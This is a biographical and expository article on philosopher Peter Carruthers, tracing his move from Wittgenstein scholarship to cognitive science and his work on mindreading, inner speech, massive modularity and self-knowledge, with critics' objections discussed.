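# Peter Carruthers: his career and main books

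## Training in Leeds and Oxford, first posts and the turn to cognitive science

Peter Carruthers (born 1952) is a British philosopher of mind who has taught at the University of Maryland since 2001 and is now a Distinguished University Professor there. He writes about consciousness, how people know their own thoughts, the role of language in thinking, and how much of the mind is innate. He approaches these old philosophical subjects through cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychology, linguistics, neuroscience, philosophy and related fields. In the *Faculty Directory* of Maryland's Brain and Behavior Institute, Carruthers reports having published 13 books and around 100 articles and chapters, some of them in scientific journals such as *Proceedings of the Royal Society B*.

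Carruthers changed course mid-career, which gives people who study minds another reason to follow his work. He began as a specialist on Wittgenstein, in a tradition that kept philosophy well apart from the sciences, and then turned to cognitive science. Later he also gave up a theory of consciousness that he had defended at book length.

### Education and early posts

Carruthers took up philosophy as a teenager because he hoped it would make him reason more clearly, he told Richard Marshall in an interview for the magazine *3:AM*. He was also curious about how the mind works, and he applied to university to study philosophy and psychology together. But his psychology classes in the 1970s were "all about rats and behavioral conditioning", the use of rewards and punishments to shape an animal's behavior. He found them deathly dull and switched to philosophy alone.

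Carruthers took his BA at the University of Leeds in 1975 and his MPhil there in 1977. He trained at Leeds "as a Wittgensteinian", as he puts it on his University of Maryland page, before going to Oxford. Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951), an Austrian who spent much of his working life in Cambridge, held that philosophical problems grow out of misunderstandings of language. On this view, a philosopher's job is to clear up those misunderstandings, and laboratory findings are of little help.

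After Leeds, Carruthers went to Balliol College, Oxford, where he finished his doctorate (DPhil) in 1980. His supervisor was Michael Dummett, who became Oxford's Wykeham Professor of Logic in 1979 and, according to Wikipedia's *Michael Dummett*, won acclaim for his work on the German logician Gottlob Frege. Frege also appears in Carruthers's first monograph.

He then held lectureships at Oxford, St Andrews, Queen's University Belfast and Essex before moving to Sheffield, where he founded a centre for cognitive studies. A speaker's biography from the Catholic university in Lima, PUCP's *Peter Carruthers*, adds Michigan to the places where he taught. Carruthers gives no years for these early posts in his biographical notes at Maryland. In *Human Knowledge and Human Nature*, Carruthers (1992) thanks his students at Essex and Michigan, who had to use drafts of the book as a text, for their objections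 and for "their frequent incomprehension". He began writing the book in July 1988, so he must have taught at both universities between then and 1992.

### Two books on the *Tractatus*

Wittgenstein published the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, a short book of numbered remarks, in 1921. Its central problem is how a sentence can say anything about the world. The book opens with the claim that the world is "the totality of facts, not of things". A room with a cup on the table contains the same things as a room with that cup under the table, but the facts differ. Wittgenstein held that a sentence is a picture of a possible fact. Its parts stand for things, and their arrangement shows how those things would have to be related for the sentence to be true.

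According to *Wittgenstein Tractatus*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Notre Dame, the first two of the seven sections of Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* set out a metaphysics (an account of what the world is ultimately made of), the next three a theory of representation, and the last two the consequences for science, value and philosophy itself. Carruthers published a monograph on the theory of representation and later one on the metaphysics.

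In *Tractarian Semantics*, Carruthers (1989) argues that Wittgenstein's doctrines about meaning can stand without his metaphysics and deserve to be read in the same way as Frege's work. Frege had distinguished what an expression refers to from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but present it differently, which is why it took astronomy to establish that they are one object. Philosophers of language have used that distinction for a century without accepting everything else Frege believed. Presumably Carruthers wanted readers of the *Tractatus* to have the same freedom, so that they could learn from its account of sentences even if they rejected its picture of reality.

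In *Tractarian Semantics*, Carruthers discusses, among other topics, the existence of thoughts and the relation between thinking and using language, taking a side in a dispute that continued after the book. Wittgenstein calls a thought both a logical picture of facts and a proposition with a sense. The paper *Thoughts of the Tractatus* places Carruthers with H. O. Mounce and Peter Winch among the non-mentalists, who hold that a thought is essentially no different from a written or spoken sentence, since each depicts a state of affairs by combining signs. Norman Malcolm and Peter Hacker are among those who read "thought" psychologically. They can cite a 1919 letter in which Wittgenstein told Bertrand Russell that a thought consists of psychical constituents, not words. The letter is awkward for the non-mentalists, though it is weaker evidence than the text of the *Tractatus*, and Wittgenstein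 added that finding out what the constituents are was not his business.

In the second and more ambitious monograph, *The metaphysics of the Tractatus*, Carruthers (1990) tries to show that there are strong arguments for Wittgenstein's metaphysical doctrines and to find exactly where Wittgenstein's later views diverge from his early ones.

The doctrine most in need of defence is that of "simples", objects with no parts, of which everything else consists. One argument for them runs roughly as follows. A watch can be taken to pieces, so whether a sentence about it makes sense seems to depend on whether the pieces are together. If every name stood for something of this kind, the sense of each sentence would depend on the truth of another, without end. Analysis must therefore stop at names for things that cannot be taken apart. Wittgenstein gave few such arguments. The *Tractatus* contains no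 explicit argument for the related claim that the analysis of any proposition ends in one whose real components are all names, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wittgenstein’s Logical Atomism*, and some commentators have concluded that argument was not what chiefly moved him. Carruthers tries to supply the missing arguments, giving one chapter to weak arguments for simples and another to stronger ones. A reader may wonder how many of the stronger ones are Wittgenstein's own, since Carruthers's first aim is mainly to show that the doctrine is defensible rather than to explain why Wittgenstein held it.

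Carruthers locates the break between Wittgenstein's early and late philosophies in the early belief that logic is objective. On that view, once somebody has fixed what "add two" means, the right answer in every new case is settled, whether or not anyone ever works it out. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953, Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to add two and who, on passing 1000, writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. Nothing in the earlier examples, or in what the teacher had in mind, seems to rule out the pupil's reading. Carruthers takes the objectivity of logic to be the real target of these passages on following a rule. If he is right, a reader choosing between the two Wittgensteins has to decide first whether logic is objective, and can leave the simples until afterwards.

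### From souls to innate knowledge

Carruthers's earliest book was *Introducing Persons*, a textbook in the philosophy of mind that Croom Helm published in 1986. It starts with the problem of other minds (how I can know that other people have thoughts and feelings), goes on to the soul and the brain, and ends with chapters on life after death for materialists and on the boundaries of persons.

Carruthers reworked his 1986 book as *The Nature of the Mind* in 2004, and the changes give a fair idea of how far his views had moved. The 1986 version included a chapter called "Privacy and Meaning", a title that recalls Wittgenstein's late argument that no word could get its meaning from a purely private sensation. The 2004 version has no chapter of that name. In it Carruthers argues instead that our everyday concepts of belief, pain and other mental states belong to a theory of how minds work, that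 this theory is probably innate, and that its innateness helps to solve the problem of other minds. He even warns readers that the opening chapters, with their proofs for and against the soul from reason alone, may strike them as "somewhat dry and narrowly philosophical".

Carruthers's turn to cognitive science first shows in *Human Knowledge and Human Nature*, which began as a set of lectures. In the spring of 1988 he agreed to teach British empiricism at a Sino-British summer school in philosophy, planned for Beijing in August 1989. He had the texts ready by May, but the organisers cancelled the session after the army suppressed the demonstrations in Tiananmen Square on 4 June. Oxford University Press published the reworked lectures in 1992. *The Animals Issue*, his book on the moral standing of animals, appeared the same year.

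Empiricists such as John Locke and David Hume traced knowledge to experience. In the book's *Introduction*, Carruthers splits their position into two denials. First, they denied nativism, the view that much of the mind's structure is innate, and so held that all concepts come from experience and that we learn every subject through the same general mechanisms. Second, they denied that anyone can gain substantial knowledge of the world by thought alone. ("Substantial" excludes logic and mathematics if, as most empiricists said, those concern only relations among our own concepts.) Carruthers accepts the second denial but rejects the first. He observes that even Locke and Hume had to allow some innate equipment, since "one cannot, from nothing, learn how to learn". The dispute is over how extensive that equipment is and whether it includes information about particular domains such as language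 or vision. He names the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor as contemporaries who oppose the empiricists on this point.

In the chapter *Powers of Mind*, Carruthers asks whether someone who agrees with Chomsky about innateness can still be an empiricist. If not, he writes, empiricism "should now be pronounced dead, given the strength of the nativist case". He tries to reconcile the two by looking for the core of empiricism in something other than its hostility to innate ideas. In the next chapter he turns to evolution, which offers a natural explanation of how a creature could be born with knowledge. He then suggests that innate concepts may help to answer sceptics who doubt that we know anything about an outside world.

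All this is still traditional philosophy, concerned mainly with Plato, Descartes and Locke. But Carruthers had committed himself to a view about what infants are born with, which psychologists can test.

### Nagel's bat and the "theoretical psychologist"

Carruthers has explained the change of direction at least twice, in slightly different ways. The first explanation is in the University of Maryland's *Arts and Humanities Faculty Named 2018 Distinguished University Professors* (2018), a profile for which he gave an interview. It traces the change to a reading group on the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, which he joined during his first tenure-track job, at an unnamed university. He had been educated in British and European philosophy, which traditionally separated philosophy sharply from science, while American philosophers tended to treat the two as continuous. "All of that stuff is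 so much more fun," he said, and he decided that the Americans had the better approach.

Carruthers does not mention a reading group in the interview with Marshall. He says he went back to cognitive science "a dozen or more years later", counting from his student days, at first through Nagel and Daniel Dennett. He found them so much more exciting than Wittgenstein's texts that he "gradually" switched. Since he had dropped psychology by 1975 at the latest, this suggests that he returned in the middle or late 1980s.

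The two accounts are compatible if that first permanent-track job lasted into those years, but the posts are undated, so it is unclear whether it did. The books support the interview's account of the pace of the change. His two Wittgenstein monographs came out in 1989 and 1990, when by his own reckoning he was probably already reading cognitive science. A reading group may have started the change, but it took years to show in print.

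The profile mentions Nagel's most famous essay, "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", from 1974. Bats find their way by echolocation, emitting shrieks and detecting objects from the echoes. Nagel supposes that bats have experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be one. He argues that a zoologist could learn everything about the bat's ears, brain and behaviour and still not know what perceiving by echo is like for the bat. Philosophers use the term "phenomenal consciousness" for this felt side of experience, such as what it is like for a creature to see, hear or feel pain. It differs from being awake and from being able to pick up and use information. A thermostat uses information in a small way, but most people suppose that it feels nothing.

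Nagel's essay is an odd introduction to cognitive science, because Nagel doubted that the science of the day had any idea how to explain consciousness. Carruthers adopted the Americans' way of working but not Nagel's pessimism, and by 2000 he had published a book-length theory of phenomenal consciousness with the word "naturalistic" in its subtitle. He has since come to think the question less important. He titled the last of his four lectures in Bochum in March 2025 "Stop Caring About (Phenomenal) Consciousness" (University of Maryland, *Peter giving Carnap Lectures in Bochum*, 2025).

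Carruthers now describes himself as a "theoretical psychologist". He told Marshall that his model is theoretical physics, which "takes other people's data and tries to make sense of them". He sees the difference between philosophers and cognitive scientists as largely one of scope. A psychologist typically studies one mental phenomenon closely, while a philosopher asks whether mental states are real, or whether they cause anything. The philosopher can therefore try to fit the detailed findings into a wider theory, and the scientist can sometimes borrow that theory or a useful distinction. Wittgenstein, by contrast, had written in the *Tractatus* that psychology is no closer to philosophy than any other natural science.

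His work on creativity, which he calls tentative, shows the method on a small scale. Researchers commonly divide creative activity into a phase that generates ideas and a phase that selects among them. The first phase looks partly random, because the most creative people also tend to be the most productive, with more failures as well as more successes than others. Biologists know that a gazelle fleeing a predator twists and leaps in an apparently random sequence, which makes it hard to catch. Jazz improvisers often report surprise at what they have just played. Carruthers links these existing findings by suggesting that human creativity reuses an old animal mechanism for producing unpredictable actions. The weakness of this method is that any fault in the data carries over into the theory, and a link that fits the findings neatly may still prove false when tested.

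Carruthers does not think philosophers should rush to run experiments themselves. He told Marshall that designing experiments well takes a long apprenticeship, and that psychologists' reactions to some of the work philosophers had done on their own left him embarrassed for his discipline. He advised philosophers to collaborate with someone who has that training. In 2018 he was still saying "I don't do experiments", though he mentions in his directory entry two experimental collaborations that grew out of his work, one with colleagues at Maryland and one with colleagues in Britain.

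## The Hang Seng Centre at Sheffield and its edited volumes

Carruthers had followed his own advice about collaboration for years. In 1992 he founded the Hang Seng Centre for Cognitive Studies at the University of Sheffield, where philosophers worked with psychologists, linguists, anthropologists, neuroscientists and students of animal behaviour. According to the Centre, the Hang Seng Bank of Hong Kong endowed it through the generosity of Sir Q. W. Lee, and Carruthers was its director until 2000. He was also head of department at Sheffield for a time, according to his University of Maryland profile.

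In the centre's projects, researchers from several disciplines meet in workshops over a year or more, hold one or more international conferences, and then write new essays for a collected volume. Contributors can therefore answer one another in the same book, as Carruthers does in the first volume.

He co-edited seven of these volumes. *Theories of Theories of Mind* (1996), edited with the psychologist Peter K. Smith, is about how people understand others' thoughts and feelings, how children come to do so, why some do not, and whether other species can. *Language and Thought* (1998), with the psychologist Jill Boucher, is about whether language is involved in thinking or only communicates it. *Evolution and the Human Mind* (2000), with the archaeologist Andrew Chamberlain, covers the evolution of the mind's specialised systems, language, and the ability to think about thinking.

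The other four came out after Carruthers left for Maryland in 2001. *The Cognitive Basis of Science* (2002), which he edited with the Rutgers philosopher Stephen Stich and the Sheffield psychologist Michael Siegal, is about which features of the human mind, culture and child development make science possible. The three volumes of *The Innate Mind* (2005, 2006 and 2007), which he edited with Stich and the Sheffield philosopher Stephen Laurence, are about how much of the mind is innate.

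### Theory or simulation?

Mindreading, in this literature, is the capacity to attribute thoughts and feelings to other people and to oneself. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), you know that Steve wants a banana and believes there are none at home but some at the grocery store. You can then explain why he has just gone out, predict where he is heading, and meet him there. Researchers agree that people do this but disagree about how.

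Psychologists test children's capacity to understand other minds with the false-belief task. In a common version, a child watches a doll put away a marble and leave, then sees somebody move the marble. Most three-year-olds expect the doll to look where the marble really is. By four or five, most children expect her to look where she left it, while autistic children tend to pass much later, if at all. In *When are the neighbours in?* (1996), his Times Higher Education review of the 1996 volume, David Elwell recounts that the task grew out of primatologists' question of whether chimpanzees understand minds. Suggestions from the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Gilbert Harman led to the test.

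Simulation theorists hold that we use our own minds as models of other people's. To predict a chess opponent's move, I imagine being in her position with her aims, let my own decision-making run on these pretend inputs, and attribute the result to her. The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each put forward a modern version in 1986. One advantage of simulation is that I need no store of facts about how people work, since my own mind is a working example. Heal adds that a person has a vast number of beliefs, only a few of which bear on any one decision. Predicting the decision purely from a theory would require a further theory of which beliefs matter when, and nobody knows what that would look like. If I simulate the decision instead, my own mind picks out the relevant beliefs, as it already does when I make decisions myself.

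Theory-theorists hold that we apply a largely unspoken theory of how perceptions, beliefs, desires and actions are related. In *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, Nichols, Stich and colleagues (1996) use our mistakes to support this view. If I predict what someone will do by simulating them, I should go wrong only when their mind works differently from mine or when I start from the wrong beliefs and desires. Nichols and Stich's group claims that some wrong predictions have neither cause. Theory-theorists can explain these, because a theory can contain errors.

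In *Simulation and Self-knowledge*, his chapter in the same volume, Carruthers defends the theory view but gives simulation a limited role. Suppose you believe that a brick is a cube. I can predict that you will be surprised if it looks oblong from another angle, because I would be. To make such predictions by theory alone, I would need a theory of every concept you have, including *cow* and *car*, which I could hardly have learned or been born with. But he denies that simulation could supply our concepts of belief and desire in the first place, and presses the point by asking how simulation theorists account for our knowledge of our own minds.

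The philosopher Alvin Goldman and the psychologist Paul Harris defend a version in which we notice what we would decide and then ascribe that decision to the other person. This requires us to recognise our own intentions already. If we recognise them by their typical causes and effects, we are using a theory after all. If we recognise them by how they feel, then judging that today is Tuesday must feel different from judging that it is Wednesday, and Carruthers doubts that it does. He suggests a possible reply for Goldman and Harris, that perhaps we think in silent sentences and recognise each by its sound. But "If the party is a bore I shall go to sleep" can express an intention or a prediction, and Carruthers says he knows at once which he has in mind without relying on any difference in feeling.

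Gordon's version of simulation theory does not rely on introspection. On his account, a child learns to put "I believe that" in front of what she would assert anyway, and comes to understand beliefs by pretending to be other people. Carruthers objects that simulation needs behaviour to explain. It could reveal a person's own thought only after she had acted on it, and many thoughts never lead to action.

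The three accounts also make different predictions about children. Goldman and Harris's account predicts that children will get their own mental states right before other people's, Gordon's predicts the reverse, and theory-theory predicts no difference. Carruthers cites findings from the psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman that the two kinds of error appear and disappear together, with a child who makes mistakes about what somebody else believed just as likely to make them about what she herself believed.

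This is good evidence against the two ambitious versions of simulation. It is not evidence against Heal's more modest version, which Carruthers accepts, and Elwell thought the volume pointed to a consensus with elements of both views. Carruthers also relied on the claim, which he later gave up, that we know our own conscious judgements and decisions immediately, without interpreting ourselves. He already allowed exceptions in 1996, such as when people choosing among identical objects tend to take one on the right, and then say they chose it because it was more attractive or had a brighter colour.

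According to its abstract on PhilPeople, *The Philosophy of Psychology* (1999), by Carruthers and his Sheffield colleague George Botterill, defends a robust realism about folk psychology, the common-sense understanding of the mind, and about the prospects for making it part of natural science. Realism here means that beliefs and desires exist and do roughly what common sense says they do. If our everyday notions of belief and desire belong to a theory, scientists might one day show that theory to be false. Some philosophers, notably Paul Churchland, expect them to, but Carruthers and Botterill resist that conclusion. Carruthers also wrote *Phenomenal Consciousness* (2000) at Sheffield.

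### Does language do any of the thinking?

The idea that we think in silent sentences was Carruthers's own, and he had developed it in *Language, Thought and Consciousness* (1996). His position there fell between Dummett's and Fodor's. Dummett, his former supervisor, held that there can be no thought without language. Fodor, like most cognitive scientists, held that we use language only to communicate thoughts and that we think in some other medium. Carruthers agreed with Fodor that much thought needs no language, but he argued that when we think consciously in inner speech, the silent sentence is part of the thought and not just a report of it.

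Dummett allowed animals "proto-thoughts", visual images laid over the scene in front of them, but held that these could occur only in connection with current circumstances and behaviour. Against this, he could point out that a chimpanzee may spend months building an alliance with one male to oust another, which is hard to describe in terms of proto-thoughts.

The case against Fodor is less secure. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt asked people to note what was in their minds whenever they heard a bleep through headphones. All the subjects without schizophrenia reported some inner speech, on between 7 and 80 per cent of occasions. But the samples were small, and even frequent inner speech may only be a commentary on thinking that happens elsewhere. Carruthers saw this difficulty, and asked why we should suppose that words are part of the thinking if we can think all the same things without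 them.

His answer was to propose a role for language that nothing else could fill. In *Thinking in language?*, his chapter in the 1998 volume, Carruthers suggested that language might serve as a lingua franca between the mind's specialised systems. After moving to Maryland, he made this the main thesis of a long article, *The Cognitive Functions of Language* (Carruthers, 2002). He assumes there that one system deals with the geometry of a place, another with the colours and other features of objects, another with people, and so on. The geometrical system might produce the thought that a toy is in the corner with a long wall on the left, and another system the thought that it is by a blue wall. Because grammar has slots for extra adjectives, the language system can combine the two into a sentence about a long blue wall. Carruthers claims that, outside simple practical reasoning, all human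 thinking that combines subjects in this way uses sentences, even when the thinking is unconscious and the sentences have no sound.

His main evidence comes from experiments on how animals and people reorient themselves. In 1986 Ken Cheng let rats find food in a rectangular box, took them out, disoriented them and put them back. They searched equally often in the correct corner and the diagonally opposite one, which has the same shape, and ignored colours and smells that distinguished the two. Linda Hermer and Elizabeth Spelke found the same in young children. The best predictor of a child's success was whether she used phrases such as "left of the red one". Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and a colleague then tested adults, who normally find the task easy. Those who had to repeat speech heard through headphones did badly, while those who had to copy a rhythm with their hands did almost as well as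 usual.

The article appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which prints long articles followed by short commentaries from other researchers and the author's reply. In their commentary, Giorgio Vallortigara and Valeria Anna Sovrano, who study animal cognition, pointed out that chickens, pigeons, monkeys and even fish can solve the problem that rats cannot. Since fish have no language, it seems that combining shape with colour does not require it. Carruthers had suggested that such animals might use the two kinds of information one after the other, first finding the blue wall and then choosing the correct end, without combining them in one thought. Vallortigara and Sovrano objected that no observation of behaviour could distinguish these two possibilities.

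Carruthers replied that a difference between theories can be real before anybody knows how to test it. He added that his proposal explains why rats use landmarks well when they know which way they are facing but not when they are disoriented. A fixed preference for one kind of information would produce this result, whereas it would be odd for rats that routinely merged landmarks with geometry to lose the ability when disoriented. The reply keeps his thesis consistent with the evidence from fish, but it makes animal evidence nearly useless as a test of the thesis. The thesis then rests mainly on the human experiments, and Carruthers admits that the navigation studies cover only two kinds of information. He also cites work by Spelke and Sanna Tsivkin with Russian-English bilinguals, who recalled exact numbers better in the language they had learned them in but approximate numbers equally well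 in both.

### Nativism and its critics

Carruthers thinks many of these specialised systems are innate, including the one for mindreading, which matures as a child grows but may need certain experiences to trigger it. The volumes of *The Innate Mind* cover, in turn, the mind's innate structure and contents, its relation to culture, and the foundations of nativism.

In his 1996 chapter, Carruthers argues for innate mindreading by ruling out the alternatives. If children construct a theory of mind themselves, as scientists do, it is remarkable that they all arrive at the same one at about age four. He also doubts that a child without the concept of a false belief could discover that her earlier theory was wrong. If children instead learn the theory from adults, he finds it strange that nobody seems to teach it and that it stays the same across cultures.

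Gopnik is a leading defender of the view that children learn as scientists do. Its defenders can answer that children everywhere live among people who act on beliefs and desires, so similar evidence leads them to similar theories. It also isn't obvious that a learner needs the concept of a false belief to give up a false belief, since a rat stops pressing a lever that no longer delivers food.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello has a different objection. Only about six million years separate us from our common ancestor with chimpanzees, which he considers too short a time for a set of new mental systems to evolve. He proposes one or two biological changes, above all an ability to understand other minds, and explains the rest by culture. Carruthers replies that evolution did not have to start from nothing, since mindreading could have developed from an older system for social life. He adds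 that upright walking, hairlessness and many other bodily differences evolved in the same period.

He also cites a twin study by Claire Hughes and Robert Plomin, who attributed three-quarters of the variation in three-year-olds' mindreading to genes. This figure supports nativism less than it seems to, because it measures differences between children and nativism is a claim about what they share. A trait can be innate even if hardly any of the variation in it is genetic.

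The psychologists of reasoning Jonathan Evans and David Over accept that much quick, unconscious thinking is specialised, but say that a good deal of it results from general learning. Carruthers concedes that people may acquire some specialised systems, perhaps those for reading or chess. But he doubts that any general learning process builds them, since other specialised systems might do so.

### The centre since Carruthers

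Laurence now directs the centre with Luca Barlassina and Gerardo Viera. He also led Culture and the Mind, a five-year project at Sheffield on how the two interact, with a £538,000 grant from the UK's Arts and Humanities Research Council. According to the University of Sheffield's *Research centres*, the centre still organises seminars, workshops and conferences, and has held more than 40 workshops and conferences since 1992. The university counts seven resulting volumes, the same number that Carruthers co-edited, so the series appears to have ended with the last part of *The Innate Mind* in 2007.

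## The Maryland years: books on thought and self-knowledge, collaborators and honours

Carruthers moved to the University of Maryland in 2001 and soon became chair of the philosophy department. A biographical note on the website of the bookseller Alibris, written shortly after he left Sheffield, already gives him that title. The university's *Faculty* list now gives Fabrizio Cariani as chair. In 2026 Carruthers is still a professor there and organises a weekly reading group on philosophical and scientific papers, according to the university's *Philosophy of Mind and Cognitive Science*.

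In Maryland's 2018 profile, Carruthers said he tries out his books by "running them past students in a graduate seminar". In 2021, for example, he taught a seminar called Human Motives, three years before he published a book of that name.

### Massive modularity and Fodor's objection

In *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006), Carruthers defends massive modularity, the view that the mind, including its reasoning, consists of many specialised systems, or modules. Jerry Fodor had made the idea of modules respectable in 1983, but only for perception and language. He thought the most important feature of a module was that it is "encapsulated", meaning that it cannot draw on most of what a person knows. In a well-known illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after you measure them, because your visual system cannot use what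 you learned.

Fodor argued that reasoning cannot work like this. When we decide what to believe, anything we know might be relevant, and a fact about plants could settle a question about the stars. We also prefer beliefs that fit simply with everything else we believe. A system that does this needs access to everything we know, so it cannot be a module.

Carruthers replies that a system can be limited in how much information it consults without being barred from consulting any particular piece of it. Suppose I choose a restaurant by searching my memory until I find one good reason to prefer one place. Any fact I know might come up in the search, but only a few will. He thinks a workable mind needs no more encapsulation than this. It needs at least this much, because a system that had to check every belief before reaching a conclusion would never finish. He also argues that evolution can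 improve a complex organism more easily if its parts can change separately.

Carruthers explains the flexibility of human thought by proposing that mental modules work together in cycles. When someone imagines doing something or silently says a sentence, many systems receive the result and react to it. Their reactions shape what the person imagines or says next. Over several rounds, the person can connect ideas about plants with ideas about stars, even though no single system deals with both.

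The drawback of this reply is that it makes the word "module" cover much that Fodor never meant to exclude, because a module may now consult any belief as long as it consults only a few at a time. But Carruthers still denies that the mind contains a general-purpose reasoner, and Fodor could not have accepted that.

### Knowing one's own mind

In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), Carruthers drops the view he held at Sheffield that we know our own judgements and decisions immediately. He argues instead that we find out what we judge, believe, intend and decide by applying to ourselves the same mindreading faculty we use on other people. He calls this the Interpretive Sensory-Access theory. On his account, we have more evidence about ourselves than about others, since each of us hears only our own inner speech and sees only our own mental images. But we still have to work out what thoughts lie behind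 them, and we do it so quickly that we don't notice.

Alex Byrne, who reviewed *The Opacity of Mind* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, calls Carruthers the heir of Gilbert Ryle, who argued in 1949 that people find out about themselves in much the same way as they find out about others. Byrne thinks the title is slightly misleading, because Carruthers holds that we can know a large part of our minds without interpreting ourselves, such as when we see a red tomato or feel an urge for a drink. The theory also doesn't imply that we are usually wrong about our thoughts.

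Carruthers's main evidence is the pattern in people's mistakes about their own minds, which he uses as psychologists use visual illusions to learn how vision works. He told Marshall about people who nodded their heads while listening to a message, supposedly to test their headphones. Afterwards they expressed more confidence in the message than people who had been asked to shake their heads. They had taken their own nodding as a sign of agreement, as we do when we see others nod. In another study, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter then secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Hardly anyone noticed. Asked to explain their choice, some said they liked the woman's earrings, though the woman they had chosen wore none.

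### The essays on a fee rise

Carruthers gives particular weight to research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people are supposed to feel when their actions and beliefs conflict. In a typical experiment, students who oppose a rise in university fees write an essay in favour of one. The experimenter just tells some of them to write it, but reminds the others that the decision is theirs. Afterwards, all the students rate their opinion of the rise on a scale. In the studies Carruthers relies on, only those reminded that they had a choice change their opinion, often from strong opposition to mild opposition or even slight support.

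The traditional explanation was that these students notice the conflict between essay and belief, and change the belief to get rid of it. Scher and Cooper, in *Motivational Basis of Dissonance* (1989), tested whether the conflict matters. As Carruthers describes the study, some students argued for the rise and others against it, all of them by choice. They were told that a committee would read the essays in sequence, and that late essays would persuade in the normal way but early ones would "boomerang" and push the committee towards the opposite view. Each student learned the essay's position only after writing it, by drawing a number, apparently at random, that placed it either second or second to last.

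Students who had argued for the rise shifted as usual if their essay would come late, but not if it would boomerang. Students who had argued against the rise shifted significantly if their essay would boomerang, even though they had written what they believed. Both groups that shifted thought they had freely helped to raise fees, and Scher and Cooper concluded that dissonance comes from feeling responsible for a bad outcome.

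In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, Carruthers (2011) builds his argument on this result. The students feel bad because they seem to have done something bad. When they see the questionnaire, they imagine giving various answers. Circling the neutral 5 on a nine-point scale feels best, because if a rise would not be bad, then neither was the essay. They circle it, take their answer to be their opinion, and stop feeling bad. If they could introspect their real belief, they would know that they were lying and should feel worse. Since a direct question about a belief ought to bring it to mind if anything can, Carruthers concludes that we never have direct access to our beliefs.

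Dominic Murphy, a philosopher who shares Carruthers's general view, found a gap in this argument. He suggested that the students might really change their minds for a bad reason, as people often do, and then report their new belief correctly. Carruthers replied that when students have several ways to feel better, they use the first one offered. If the first question is about how important fees are, they call the issue unimportant and go on opposing the rise as strongly as before. He concluded that their belief had not changed before they were asked, and he saw no plausible way for the question itself to change it. Murphy offered no mechanism either, so his suggestion is incomplete, but it could still be right.

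A larger problem emerged in 2024, when Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues published *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. They repeated the basic essay experiment, without the boomerang, in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, basing it on a 1983 study with only ten people in each group. With 4,898 participants, they found no significant difference between people reminded of their free choice and people simply told to write. Both Carruthers's explanation and the traditional one need that difference. Writing against their own view did change people's reported attitudes, compared with writing a neutral essay. One simple explanation is that thinking up arguments for a position makes people a little more sympathetic to it. If so, they may be reporting a real change of mind, as Murphy suggested.

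The boomerang study may still hold up, and Carruthers has always said that no single set of data proves his theory. But in 2011 he called effects of this kind "generally robust", which is hard to say now.

### Tags, hands and quarrels with neighbours

Georges Rey, for many years Carruthers's colleague at Maryland, objects that inner speech and images provide too little information to explain how well we know ourselves. He suggests that the brain attaches tags to some of its states, much as a computer marks files ".doc" or ".jpg", and that we can detect these tags in ourselves but not in others. When people invent false explanations of their behaviour, they may just be failing to attend to the tags. Carruthers answers that almost any result can be explained afterwards as a lapse of attention, whereas his own theory predicts that the errors will occur when the cues would also mislead us about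 somebody else.

Rey's best example is of lying awake at night and suddenly picturing an argument with a neighbour. The picture fits resentment, guilt, shame or mere irritation with the city for not marking the boundary, yet he knows at once which he feels. Carruthers points out that we can hear doubt, hope or fear in a friend's voice on the telephone, with little else to go on, and that in our own case we also have our feelings. That may be enough to tell guilt from resentment, but it helps less in telling judging from merely supposing, which need not feel different. In his 1996 argument against Goldman and Harris, Carruthers himself had doubted that we could tell our judgements apart by how they feel.

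Another difficulty comes from neurology. Peters (2014), in *Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions*, discusses patients with an "anarchic hand", which acts against their wishes. One woman's left hand picked up leftover fish bones at dinner and put them in her mouth, to her dismay. Such patients don't invent an intention to explain what the hand did, although on Carruthers's theory people tend to do so. Patients with "utilisation behaviour" also act without meaning to, for instance by brushing their teeth at a doctor's appointment on seeing a toothbrush, but they find nothing odd in it. Carruthers could say that mindreading is damaged in the second group and intact in the first. But Peters cites a patient with an anarchic left hand and utilisation behaviour in the right, and one faculty can hardly be both damaged and intact. Perhaps the two hands gave that patient different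 sensations. Peters finds this explanation less convincing, but a single patient is limited evidence.

Carruthers has also helped to test the theory experimentally. If we know ourselves by mindreading, people who have trouble understanding others should also have trouble understanding their own minds. In "Linking Metacognition and Mindreading" (2021), he and the British psychologists Toby Nicholson, David Williams, Sophie Lind and Catherine Grainger reported that autistic children and adolescents were less accurate than others on an explicit test of judging their own mental performance, though not on an indirect one. Non-autistic adults also became less accurate on the explicit test when they had to do a mindreading task at the same time. This result fits Carruthers's theory, but it shows only that the two abilities share resources, not that we have no other access to our thoughts.

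His other co-authors since 2001 include several younger philosophers from Maryland. He wrote with Mark Engelbert on introspection, with Brendan Ritchie on whether animals know when they are uncertain, and with Evan Westra on how children come to understand other minds. PhilPeople's *University of Maryland, College Park* page also lists a 2020 paper with Christopher Masciari, "What explains the 'hard' problem of consciousness?"

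### Working memory and the stream of consciousness

In *The Centered Mind* (2015), Carruthers asks what we are aware of when we think, if we have no direct access to our judgements and decisions. His answer draws on working memory, which we use to hold something in mind for a few seconds, such as a telephone number we are about to dial. He explains working memory by global broadcasting. Our senses take in far more than we can use, and when we attend to part of it, that part becomes available at once to many brain systems, including those for memory, emotion, planning and speech. Humans and some other animals can use the same mechanism without anything to see or hear, by calling up an image or a silent sentence and keeping it active.

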